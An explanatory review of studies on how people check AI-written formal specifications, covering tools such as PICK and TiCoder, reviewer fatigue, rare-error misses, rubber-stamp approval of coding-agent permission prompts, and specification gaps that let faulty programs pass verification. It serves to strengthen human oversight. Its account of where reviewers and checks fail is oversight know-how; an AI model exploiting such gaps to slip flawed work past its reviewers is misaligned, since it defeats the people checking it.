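A distinguishing example is a trace, string or request that one candidate specification allows and another forbids. For instance, the trace {} {high_pressure} {high_pressure}, whose last state repeats forever, violates the valve rule but satisfies the version without its G. Someone who makes the implicit G error sees no difference between the two formulas, but could still reject the trace just by knowing that the pressure must not stay high behind a closed valve.

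In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (2026), Prasad, Austen and colleagues describe PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout), a tool they built around such examples so that a person can approve a specification without reading it. They expect people asked to approve long, abstract expressions to confirm them without much thought, as people often do with security and medical alerts.

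### How PICK works

The person describes the requirement in English, and an AI model writes several candidate specifications, usually about four. The candidates can also come from different models, or from deliberately altering a specification to reflect known misconceptions.

PICK then looks for examples that some candidates allow and others forbid. For two candidates A and B, it computes the set of examples that only A allows and the set that only B allows. If both sets are empty, the candidates mean the same thing and PICK groups them together. Otherwise it draws examples from these sets and shows them two at a time, because research on learning suggests that people notice differences better when they see contrasting cases side by side. The person accepts or rejects each example, or marks it "unsure", which has no effect.

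Each answer counts as a vote on every candidate:

| | Candidate allows the example | Candidate forbids the example |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts the example | Upvote | Downvote |
| Person rejects the example | Downvote | No vote |

PICK eliminates a candidate after two downvotes, and the winner needs at least one upvote. A candidate gets no upvote for forbidding an example the person rejects. Otherwise, it could win just because the person had rejected everything else.

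In the paper's sample run, a developer wants a regular expression (regex) for Unix file paths. A regex is a pattern that describes a set of strings; for example, `a+` matches any string of one or more a's. The AI model writes four candidates, R1 to R4, and the developer judges four strings. Each cell in the table shows the candidate's upvotes and downvotes so far.

| String | Answer | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
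|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/a/a` | Accept | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down | 0 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down |
| `../a/` | Accept | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 1 down | eliminated | 2 up, 0 down |
| `/a` | Accept | 2 up, 1 down | eliminated | | 3 up, 0 down |
| `//` | Reject | eliminated | | | 3 up, 0 down |

R4 wins, but three of the four strings tested whether it was too strict. Only `//` tested whether it was too loose, the more dangerous fault in a safety rule.

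Sometimes the person's answers rule out every candidate. The person may have misjudged an example, the AI model may have written no correct candidate, or the person may not have a consistent idea of what they want. PICK shows all the earlier answers so that the person can correct a mistake. If the person rewrites the description instead, PICK applies the earlier answers to the new candidates. Prasad and colleagues regard ending up with no candidate as a strength, because someone given a single AI-written specification might have accepted it.

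The threshold of two downvotes allows for one mistake, since the correct candidate gets a downvote whenever the person misjudges an example in either direction. If people misjudged 5% of examples and their errors were independent, the correct candidate would survive 16 examples 81% of the time with PICK's threshold, compared with 44% if a single downvote eliminated it. In pilot studies with a threshold of one, many participants eliminated every candidate. The second downvote gives much less protection to someone who has misunderstood the requirement, because they will repeat the mistake.

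Some candidates differ on only one example. The regexes `a*` and `a+`, for instance, differ only on the empty string, so neither can get two downvotes from examples that distinguish them. PICK then lowers the threshold so that a single answer decides between them.

The method works only for some languages. Software must be able to express "allowed by A but forbidden by B" as another specification in the same language, which it can do if the language is closed under negation and intersection. It must also be able to check whether two specifications are equivalent and to generate examples. Regexes and LTL meet these conditions. Access-control policies, which state who may do what to which resources, meet them once the software limits how many people and resources it considers.

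People also have to be able to judge the examples. The database language SQL meets neither requirement. No program can determine in general whether one query's results always include another's, and a person judging a query's result may have to recompute it from the underlying tables. Users of APEL, an earlier tool that asks people to judge such results, struggled with some of them even though the databases were small.

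Prasad and colleagues expect traces to be easier, because two or three states are often enough to tell long LTL formulas apart. But their LTL examples involved only three coloured lights. A state in a realistic world model might have hundreds of variables, and the reviewer would have to know which ones mattered.

### Choosing from a list or judging examples

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regexes, access-control policies and LTL, with 50 people in each condition. They used Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, to recruit people with programming experience. They also asked for experience with regexes in the regex study and familiarity with Boolean logic in the other two.

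In the regex and policy studies, participants in one group saw a list of candidates and an English description. They could choose a candidate, answer that none was correct or say that they were unsure. The other two groups judged examples in PICK, one with the list of candidates on screen and one without it.

| Correct answers | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list shown | Judged examples, list hidden |
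|---|---|---|---|
| Regex: words of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Regex: 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Regex: calendar dates | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Regex: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy: student grades | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Policy: servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged examples did better on every problem. The differences were statistically significant for both PICK groups on the words, dates and accounting policy problems, and for only one of the two groups on the times and grades problems. Seeing the list made no significant difference to people who judged examples.

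In the first regex problem, the correct regex had to match words of at least two letters, made only of a's and b's, with a b in every even position. Nineteen of the 50 people who chose from the list picked a regex that matches only words of even length. That regex wrongly rejects `aba`, but to notice this a reader has to think of trying a word with an odd number of letters.

None of the four candidate regexes for the date problem was correct, so the right answer was to reject them all. Of the 50 people who chose from the list, only 13 rejected all four, while 32 picked a wrong regex and five were unsure. The most popular regex, chosen by 19 people, allows 31 days in April, June, September and November but only 30 in January, March and the other long months. Testing it on 31 January would have revealed the fault.

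This is the only problem in the three studies that tests whether people notice when every candidate is wrong. The detection rate was 26% for people who read the list and 66% to 70% for people who judged examples. However, careless answers also tend to eliminate every candidate, which counted as correct on this problem. In the policy study, where every problem had a correct candidate, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the list group to end up with none. Their higher detection rate may therefore partly reflect a greater tendency to reject every candidate, even when one is correct.

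For a safety specification, that tradeoff could still be worthwhile, because having to look again after finding no candidate may be better than putting a wrong policy into use, where its fault might go unnoticed for a long time. Prasad and colleagues make this point but treat the pattern as exploratory because they had not planned the comparison.

Thirteen people in the regex list group said that they regularly use or write regexes, and none of them got both the word problem and the date problem right. But both problems were hard for everyone. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, only about 6% of the whole group would solve both, and there would be an almost 50% chance that none of 13 average participants did. The result suggests that regular users had no great advantage, but it can't show that experience is worthless.

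### What remained wrong

On the policy problems, people answered 40% to 46% correctly when they chose from the list and 60% to 70% correctly when they judged examples with PICK. They still got about a third of the answers wrong with PICK.

The policies were also much easier to check than real ones, which can cover hundreds of roles. The grading policy covered only faculty, students and teaching assistants, who could view or grade submitted or unsubmitted assignments. The main difficulty was that a teaching assistant can also be a student. Prasad and colleagues kept the policies small so that the list group could manage them.

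The researchers think PICK would look better with larger policies, because nobody can usefully compare several versions of a policy that is hundreds of lines long, while a request would still be one person asking to do one thing to one resource. This is plausible, but a simple request can be hard to judge if the answer depends on how dozens of rules should interact. The researchers computed the policy examples in advance because their prototype took several seconds to produce each one.

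Users would still make some errors with better examples. One wrong candidate for the variable-name problem differs from the correct regex only on names made entirely of underscores, such as `_`. PICK can show that string to the user, but the user still has to decide whether the description allows it. More than 40% of the people who judged examples got this problem wrong.

### Novices compared with trained people

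For the LTL study, Prasad and colleagues used English sentences and formulas from the earlier surveys of LTL misconceptions. The wrong candidates were formulas that people with training in LTL had written. The new participants judged traces, which the researchers drew as sequences of red, green and blue lights. They never saw a formula and needed no knowledge of LTL.

Across the three problems, these novices ended up with the correct formula in 84 of 150 cases, or 56.0%. The trained people in the two earlier studies had written a correct formula for the same sentences 43.3% and 44.0% of the time. A statistical test confirmed that the novices were at most ten percentage points worse than either trained group, the margin the researchers had set.

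The comparison is indirect because the two groups did different tasks. The trained participants had to write a formula from scratch, which the surveys had found harder than reading one. The novices only had to eliminate wrong formulas from a set of three, seven or nine that always included a correct one, and picking at random would have scored about 20%. To find out how much PICK itself helps, researchers would need to give trained people the same candidates, or compare people who judge traces with people who read formulas.

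Results also varied widely between problems, which the overall figure doesn't show. The novices did clearly better than both trained groups on "red is on in exactly one state". Readers can spot the common mistake on this problem by counting when they see a trace in which the light comes on twice.

The differences on the other two problems were not statistically significant. One of these problems used the rule that red must always be followed by blue, either immediately or later, which has the same form as the valve rule. On this problem, the researchers could not establish that the novices scored within ten points of either trained group, and the published tests imply that the novices did worse than at least one of those groups. That difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the study provides no evidence that PICK helps with this kind of rule, which matters most here.

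People who reached the correct formula judged a median of 8 traces for the problem with three candidates, 16 for the one with seven and 14 for the one with nine. The number of traces does not grow in proportion to the number of candidates because each answer counts for or against every candidate. The researchers required four upvotes for a winner in all three studies, so a user with the standard setting might finish sooner but with less evidence. How long the work took is unknown because participants could do other things while being timed.

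### Faults that every candidate shares

PICK chooses most of its examples because the candidates disagree about them. If all the candidates share a fault, they agree about the examples that would expose it, so PICK would show those examples only if it chose them on some other basis.

Suppose the valve must open within five seconds, but the English description leaves out the deadline. An AI model might write the ordinary valve rule, the version without G, and one requiring the valve to open at once. The person rejects traces on which the valve never opens and accepts those on which it opens a moment later, so the ordinary rule is selected. None of the candidates has a deadline, so the person may never see a trace on which the valve opens after ten minutes.

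Such a trace might still appear by chance. If the user rejected two of them, PICK would eliminate the ordinary rule and expose the omission. The user can also add examples, but would have to think of the late valve without help. For critical systems, Prasad and colleagues suggest that PICK could keep showing examples after only one candidate remains, some that the candidate allows and some that it forbids. They did not test how many shared faults people would find this way.

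The quality of the candidates therefore matters as much as the quality of the examples. Nine of the ten problems in the three studies included a correct candidate, and the researchers left out badly worded descriptions. Someone who uses PICK with an AI model has no assurance that the descriptions are clear or that any candidate is correct. If the model reproduces a misconception from its training text, all the candidates it generates may contain the same error.

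When an AI system translates a rule into a new world model, the old and new formulas have different variables, so software can't compare them without a dictionary that matches one set of variables to the other.

### Judging tests of a program

Program tests are also concrete examples, and programmers are used to reading them. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that asks a programmer about a few tests before showing any AI-written code. It removes the candidate programs that disagree with the programmer's answers. To choose a test, TiCoder runs every test on every candidate program and gives priority to one that about half of them pass, since either answer will then eliminate many programs.

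In their experiment, 15 programmers each did three tasks, and each task came with five programs, one of them correct. For one task, they chose among the programs directly. For another, they first said whether two AI-written tests should pass or fail, and for the third, they supplied the expected outputs themselves.

| | Average correctness | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Chose among the programs | 40% | 328 seconds |
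| First judged tests as pass or fail | 84% | 284 seconds |
| First supplied the output of each test | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. People also reported less mental effort when working with tests, and the extra step did not significantly change how long they took. The improvement is about as large as PICK's largest ones, but it comes from only 15 people and three short functions.

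One of the tests shows why asking people to judge a proposed answer can be risky. The function was supposed to find the smallest non-negative integer missing from a sorted list, so the correct answer for [1, 2, 4, 6] is 0. Everyone who saw the test with this answer approved it, but when TiCoder asked participants to supply the answer themselves, half gave 3. Some people who approved the correct answer would probably have given a wrong one themselves, and Fakhoury and colleagues acknowledge that people might not have noticed the error if the proposed answer had been 3.

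This looks like the affirmation bias people showed when judging whole specifications. It is not inevitable, since participants rejected the wrong answers proposed for another function, including one that accepted "Hello_world" as two lower-case words. PICK may reduce the risk because it doesn't propose a verdict on an example for the person to confirm. Neither study measured how the wording of the question affects the answers.

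Mistakes also do more harm in TiCoder, because one wrong answer about a test removes every program that handles that test correctly, including the right one. Fakhoury and colleagues call this a critical risk and recommend letting people skip tests they are unsure about.

TiCoder's best-known result comes from a test in which a reference solution, rather than a person, answered its questions. On two collections of programming problems, TiCoder raised the share of problems for which the model's first program was correct by an average of about 46 percentage points within five questions. The reference solution's answers were always right, so this figure is an upper estimate of what the method could achieve with a person.

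### Searching for unwanted behaviour automatically

Software can also look for faults in a single specification. In property-based testing, a program generates many inputs and checks whether a stated property holds for each. Programmers normally use this method to find faults in code. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Feng and Sergey, 2026) applies it to specifications written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs.

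Their method starts from a test case, which pairs an input with the output that people intend. It first checks that the specification covers the input, then that it accepts the intended output. If the specification rejects that output, it is too strict. Finally, the method looks for any other output that the specification accepts, which would mean that the specification is too loose. Random outputs rarely reveal this, so the software makes small changes to the intended output, such as adding 1 to a number or inserting an element into a list.

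Feng and Sergey tried this on two published collections of specifications. They found that 13 of 188 specifications from one and 18 of 104 from the other were too loose, about 10% overall. The creators of one collection, *Verina* (2025), had manually inspected and revised every specification. The creators of both collections accepted the findings.

In one case, a function had to return the last position of a number in a sorted array, or −1 if the number was absent. The specification stated what must be true if the result is at least 0 and what must be true if it is −1, but allowed any other result. A program could therefore return −2 for every input and pass verification. A reader checking the two clauses against the English description would find that both match.

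For the search, an AI model can draft the intended outputs, and people only need to confirm them. Feng and Sergey did not test whether people do this well. The 10% figure is a minimum, because random testing can miss faults.

The search for alternative outputs works only when there should be exactly one correct output, as in sorting a list. Most safety rules permit many behaviours. Under the valve rule, the valve may open now or later, and may or may not close again, so a second acceptable trace does not indicate a fault. Software could still generate such traces, but a person would have to decide which of them are dangerous.

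When a system fails verification, the verifier can return a kind of example called a counterexample, which is a trace on which the system violates its specification. Counterexamples are not always easy to read. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (2023), automotive engineers at Bosch found it challenging to interpret verification results and to understand formal notations.

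In the same study, Bosch engineers familiar with formal methods tried out a way of explaining counterexamples. They gave their impressions before and after using the explanations, but there was no comparison group. *A User-Study Protocol for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation* (Kaleeswaran and Nordmann, 2021) calls this design "pre-experimental". It can show whether engineers find the explanations helpful, but not whether the explanations help them catch more wrong specifications.

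### Learning a formula from a person's answers

PICK can only choose among the candidates it receives. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) largely removes this limitation for LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL. Its software generates every formula up to a certain size, keeps those that fit the answers so far, and chooses traces that distinguish the remaining formulas for its next questions. It has handled as many as 5.1 million candidates at once.

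In one example, a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. At one stage, the software's top candidate is a formula that requires only that a delivery happen at some time after each pickup. The software shows the user the trace {pickup} {pickup} {deliver}, on which the robot picks up a second object before delivering the first. The user rejects the trace, which rules out the formula. The software finds the right formula after 16 answers with a plain-English hint that a delivery should follow a pickup, or after 20 without the hint.

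Roy and Huang prove that the method always succeeds if the software compares all the candidates, the right formula is small enough to be among them, and every answer is correct. In their experiments, it found all 36 target formulas and needed on average fewer than seven answers beyond an initial ten. A simulated user with access to the target formula gave all of those answers. Nobody has tested the method on people, who are unlikely to answer every question correctly. One wrong answer permanently removes the right formula, as in TiCoder. With the 5% error rate used above, 16 answers would all be correct only 44% of the time.

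The method can also check its final formula against new traces, drawn at random from a chosen distribution. If the formula agrees with the person's judgement on P traces in a row, then with confidence 1 − δ its error rate on that distribution is at most

ln(1/δ) / P

To be 95% confident that the formula misclassifies no more than 1% of traces, a person would have to judge 300 of them without finding a disagreement. This bound counts every error equally and depends on how often each kind of trace occurs. If the formula wrongly allows a dangerous trace that makes up one in 10,000 of the distribution, the 300 have only about a 3% chance of including it.

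## Long rule sets and tired reviewers

A specification for a real system may contain hundreds of rules, far more than anyone judged in these experiments. No experiment appears to have measured how a reviewer's accuracy changes over a long list of formal rules. The closest evidence comes from the pilot for the study of AI-written Python assertions, in which Kaufman and colleagues saw participants' attention fall after ten cases.

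In the main experiment, people took 45 to 60 minutes to complete ten cases each and the other questions. At that pace, 200 rules would take 15 to 20 hours. Judging examples instead of formulas would not shorten the work. In the LTL study of PICK, people who reached the correct formula judged a median of 8 to 16 traces. At that rate, 200 rules would require 1,600 to 3,200 judgements. Prasad and colleagues expect people to make more errors as the number of questions increases, but they did not measure this.

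Researchers usually keep their experiments short to avoid tiring participants, but someone who has to approve a whole specification can't shorten the task. In *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017), participants checked 34 statements of intent against specifications of an aircraft collision avoidance system. The researchers planned for this to take about 30 minutes so that people would not lose interest and drop out.

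Reviewers might miss errors in a long list of rules because they are tired, because there are too many rules to keep in mind, because errors are rare, or because approving has become a habit. The evidence on each of these causes comes from other tasks, such as reviewing code and searching X-ray images.

### Position in the list

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether code reviewers miss more defects in the last file than in the first. They asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a change to five short Java files. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the researchers swapped those two files for about half of the participants.

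One defect was in a discount rule. According to the description, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The other was a missing `break` statement, which doubled the shipping cost to the UK.

| Participants who found the defect | File shown first | File shown last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Shipping cost | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

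The odds of finding the discount defect were 64% lower when its file came last. The odds were also lower for the shipping defect. That difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a real effect.

Tiredness may not be the reason. The five files had only about 50 lines each, and participants had the first on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. They may have become less attentive, run out of working memory or wanted to finish. Roughly three-quarters of participants said that the position of the defects had not affected whether they found them.

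*Social Turing Tests* (2012) gives more direct evidence of fatigue. Experts and paid crowd workers went through a series of social network profiles and decided which were fake. The experts sped up as they went without becoming less accurate, but the crowd workers' accuracy tended to fall. Expertise may therefore protect against fatigue, although the crowd workers also had a financial reason to rush.

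In real projects, a file's position in a review seems to have only a small effect on missed bugs. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, studied 330,343 reviewed changes from 182 open-source projects. Among files that developers soon modified again, the modification was part of a bug fix for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of those in thirtieth. Only large changes have a thirtieth file, so part of this difference may come from the size of the change. The measure is also crude, since it counts more than half of these files as buggy.

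The size of a change had a clearer effect on how often reviewers commented. Each additional file lowered the odds of a comment on any given file by about 9%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%. However, files that later needed a bug fix had received slightly more comments than the others. An organisation that counts comments to check whether its reviewers are paying attention would therefore learn little about what they miss.

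### The size of the rule set

More rules could cause even a fresh reviewer to make errors. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) gave people rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A typical rule linked conditions such as "rainy and grumpy" to food groups such as "dairy or vegetables". Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one condition would change the verdict.

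The rule sets had two, five or ten lines. Each additional line slowed people by about one second, but the number of lines had no significant effect on accuracy. This is limited reassurance, because Lage and colleagues excluded more than half of the people they recruited, mostly for failing practice questions, and told the rest to put accuracy before speed. They think this is why the added difficulty affected speed instead of accuracy. People could also answer each question by finding the line that applied, whereas someone who approves a rule set as safe has to consider all the lines together, and most likely more than ten of them, since ten lines is short for a specification.

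New concepts slowed people down more than new lines did. Each new concept added about six seconds, and people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when it was written out in the rules. A world model contains many such definitions. A variable like `distance` can make a rule much shorter, but the reviewer has to look up what it means and remember it.

People were also less accurate on questions about a changed condition than on plain predictions. Safety review consists largely of such "what if" questions.

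Lage and colleagues cite two other experiments that suggest format and length can affect accuracy. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) reports that people were more accurate with decision tables than with other formats in a credit-scoring task. In a study of house prices, people found it harder to predict a model's output accurately when its explanation was longer.

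### Rare errors

Half of the specifications in the 2023 capture-the-flag experiment were invalid. Reviewers in a competent organisation would encounter far fewer errors, and people searching for rare things tend to miss them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to find tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

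*Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reproduced the effect with 20 young adults, half of whom could press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Images that contained a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | False alarms, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 10% |

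If "no tool" counts as an approval, approvals from people who could not correct themselves were about a third as strong when tools were rare. The ratio that measures an approval's value, where lower is better, rose from 0.10 to 0.31. Reviewers may similarly catch a smaller share of errors at work than in a test where half of the specifications are wrong.

Rarity had no significant effect on people who could correct their answers. They had often seen the tool but had already pressed the wrong key. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity might not matter in slower work, and pointed to a radiology study that found no effect. Radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, while participants in the experiment spent less than three seconds on an image. But only ten people could make corrections, so the rise in their misses from 4% to 10% may have been real. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with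 probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that later work also found the effect in trained radiologists and airport screeners.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), the largest review of these experiments so far, combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to distinguish targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals showed no significant advantage over novices. The true effect may be smaller than the published average, because small studies reported the most extreme results and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

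It is uncertain how far this applies to formal specifications, because people who approve them seldom learn whether they were right. The effect was larger when participants got this feedback after every answer, and in some tasks, such as matching unfamiliar faces and spotting road hazards, it appeared only with feedback. Caruso and colleagues also describe classification tasks in which people without feedback instead broadened their idea of the rare category. A reviewer who did this would raise more false alarms.

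How often each kind of error appears may matter, as well as how often errors appear overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a luggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees formulas with a missing G might therefore catch those and still overlook a rarer kind of error.

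### Approval as a habit

Many companies regularly ask managers to confirm that employees still need their access to computer systems. This resembles re-approval, because someone has already approved the access and most of it is probably still appropriate. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize* (2014), Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people who do this work. The difficulties they identified included the number of access rights, their technical complexity and the frequency of the reviews.

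The researchers then designed an interface around the context that reviewers need, such as a person's job and access history. Compared with two commercial designs, it made people faster in five of seven tasks, but more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, produce requests much faster. Many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of these prompts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some may have replaced approving each step with a different kind of supervision.

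A high approval rate does not prove that people are approving requests without checking them. If 7% of the requests were bad, users who rejected exactly those would approve 93% and catch every error, while users who rejected 7% at random would have the same approval rate, but their approvals would carry no information about which requests were good.

A related problem is automation complacency, in which people check an automated system less carefully than they should because it usually works. In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They attribute it to busy operators directing their attention to whatever seems most likely to need action, which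 is rarely a reliable machine.

An engineer who approves AI-written translations between other duties is in this position. If the first hundred translations are correct, the engineer reasonably spends less time on the next one, so the engineer's detection rate falls as the AI system becomes more reliable. Fewer errors may still get through, because there are fewer to catch, but the approval contributes less and less to that result.

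### Rules that interact

Even a reviewer who never tired would need to do more than read each rule once. Suppose the pressure vessel also has a rule that the relief valve must stay shut during a fire, because the gas is flammable:

- `G(high_pressure → F valve_open)`
- `G(fire → not valve_open)`

Each rule is sensible on its own, but no controller can obey both if the pressure rises during a fire that never goes out. Software that only checks whether the two rules can be true together will find no conflict, because both are true on any trace without a fire or high pressure. A stronger check tests whether some controller could obey the rules whatever its surroundings do. This reveals the conflict, but a person still has to decide which rule should take priority.

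A system must obey all its rules at once, so a gap in one rule does no harm if another rule covers it. The valve rule's missing deadline may be acceptable if another rule requires the heater to be off whenever the pressure is high. A reviewer who reads only the valve rule cannot tell whether the gap is covered. If someone later loosens the heater rule, the missing deadline becomes dangerous even though the valve rule hasn't changed.

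The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of rules. With n rules, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 200 rules form 19,900 pairs. At two minutes per pair, a reviewer would need about 663 hours to check them all, or more than sixteen 40-hour weeks.

Checking every pair would still not be enough. Consider three rules for a vessel with two valves:

- `G(valve_1 or valve_2)`: at least one valve is always open.
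- `G(maintenance → not valve_1)`: the first valve stays shut during maintenance.
- `G(maintenance → not valve_2)`: the second valve stays shut during maintenance.

A controller can obey any two of these rules during maintenance, but not all three. Two hundred rules form 1,313,400 groups of three.

Most of these combinations are harmless, and software can search for contradictions without getting tired. It can also group rules that share variables, so a reviewer has fewer pairs to consider. However, rules with no shared variables can still interact through the world model. For example, the heater and the valve both affect the pressure, and grouping rules by variable would not reveal that connection.

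### Countermeasures

None of these researchers tested whether shorter sessions, the obvious remedy for tiredness, help people catch more errors in formal rules. Shorter sessions also separate rules that belong together. If a reviewer reads 200 rules in twenty sessions of ten, only 900 of the 19,900 pairs of rules fall within a single session. Rahman and colleagues found a possible sign of this problem in code. Over 60% of files in changes of two or three files needed later bug fixes, compared with 35% of files in changes of ten. The researchers suggest that very small changes may give reviewers too little context.

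Reordering can put the riskiest items first. *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process* (2023) compared alphabetical order with an order called Code Diff on 51,566 past reviews from one software project. Files that had received comments tended to be nearer the top under Code Diff. No reviewers worked in the new order, so the study does not show that they would have found more bugs.

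Giving two reviewers opposite orders to offset the effect of position would probably help only a little. The rates that Fregnan and colleagues measured imply that at least one of two independent reviewers would find a defect like the one in the discount rule 75% of the time with opposite orders. If both used the same order, the figure would average 72%, assuming the defect was equally likely to be first or last.

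Many review tools show only what has changed. This saves a lot of reading, but it hides the unchanged rules that a change affects. It also fails when a variable keeps its name but gets a new definition. None of these studies compared reviewers who saw only the changes with reviewers who saw the whole specification.

Researchers have tested other remedies for missing rare targets, mostly in visual search, and many have failed. Among those Becker and colleagues list, making people wait before answering did not eliminate the effect, and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough. The second result is discouraging for Rahman and colleagues' proposal that review tools display which files a reviewer has covered.

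Having two people search gave mixed results, but dividing the work by type of target was more promising. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* cites an experiment in which people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different kind. In a specification review, one person could look only for missing deadlines and another only for rules that never apply. Nobody appears to have tried this with formal rules.

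Attempts to make people more careful have also had mixed results. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, falsely told participants that they had missed cancers. The participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. When the false feedback covered both kinds of error, misses did not fall and false alarms still rose. Signing a pledge helped people search for letters, but not for cancers in mammograms.

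Becker and colleagues had more success by scattering extra images, each known to contain a target, through the task. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Students found more of the rare targets when the task included these images or a block of extra images, half of which contained a target. False alarms stayed rare. The extra images came with feedback, but further tests suggested they helped mainly by making targets seem more common.

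The benefit depended on whether the planted targets resembled the real ones. When students searched for both T and O, they improved most on the letter that appeared more often in the extra images. If the same is true of specifications, planting formulas with a missing G would help reviewers notice other missing Gs, but might not help them much with missing deadlines. Organisations could also use planted errors to measure how many errors their reviewers catch.

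## Errors found in specifications that people had already approved

Errors have also turned up in specifications that engineers and researchers had accepted and relied on in their own work. These people usually have more expertise, more time and more reason to get a specification right than the participants in these experiments, most of whom had little training or little at stake.

### Rules that pass for the wrong reason

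Suppose a verifier confirms that a controller satisfies the valve rule, `G(high_pressure → F valve_open)`. The result is worthless if `high_pressure` is never true in the world model, perhaps because an engineer linked the variable to the wrong sensor. The left side of the rule is then always false, so the rule holds whatever the valve does. Computer scientists call such a pass vacuous, meaning that some part of the formula makes no difference to the result.

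Software can check whether a rule passed only because its condition never occurs. It alters the formula and runs the verifier again. Replacing `F valve_open` with "false" in `G(high_pressure → F valve_open)` gives `G(high_pressure → false)`, which means that the pressure is never high. If the system also satisfies this version, the original pass was not evidence about the valve.

Beer, Ben-David and colleagues, who verified hardware at IBM, reported in 1997 that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new design. In their experience, a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or the model of its environment, so the 20% is not a rate of specification errors alone. But engineers had thought these formulas ready to run, and without a check for vacuity they would have seen only that the formulas passed.

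Ben-David and Kupferman note in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results* that later users regarded some of these warnings as meaningless. For example, if a valve opens every few seconds regardless of the pressure, `high_pressure` makes no difference to the valve rule, and a tool would report a vacuous pass. The engineers may have designed the valve to work that way, so a person still has to decide whether each warning matters.

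### Bugs in formally verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three research systems that came with machine-checked proofs, as reported in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. The systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, each keep copies of data on several servers. The researchers read the code and specifications, and ran the servers while a program duplicated network packets and made disk operations fail.

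| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed protocols | 0 | |
| Specification | 2 | Servers may carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries can lead the tool to accept incorrect programs |
| Code connecting the verified parts to the network and disks | 11 | The server erases its old snapshot of the data before saving the new one |

The first error was in IronFleet's specification. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, so a server asked once to add 1 to a counter might add 2. IronFleet's servers ignored duplicate requests, but the specification did not require them to. Fonseca and colleagues turned this protection off by changing seven lines of code, and the altered program still passed verification.

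IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was an error. They said they had known about the omission, that their definition of the guarantee did not cover duplicates, and that the application running on the servers could remove them. In response, they added a comment to the source code. Fonseca and colleagues still count the omission as a bug because applications generally expect such a system to handle each request exactly once, but they admit the gap was not obvious to them at first. When experts disagree about what a specification should guarantee, they will also disagree about whether a reviewer who approved it made a mistake.

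The other specification error was in a test program for Chapar. One user uploads a photo and then a post announcing it, and anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The program waited until the post read "Uploaded" and should then have checked the photo. Instead, it checked that the post was not empty, which was always true by that point.

Neither error made the existing servers misbehave, but both would have allowed a faulty later version to pass. That is a serious weakness if an AI system keeps rewriting the program and people rely on the old specification to catch its mistakes.

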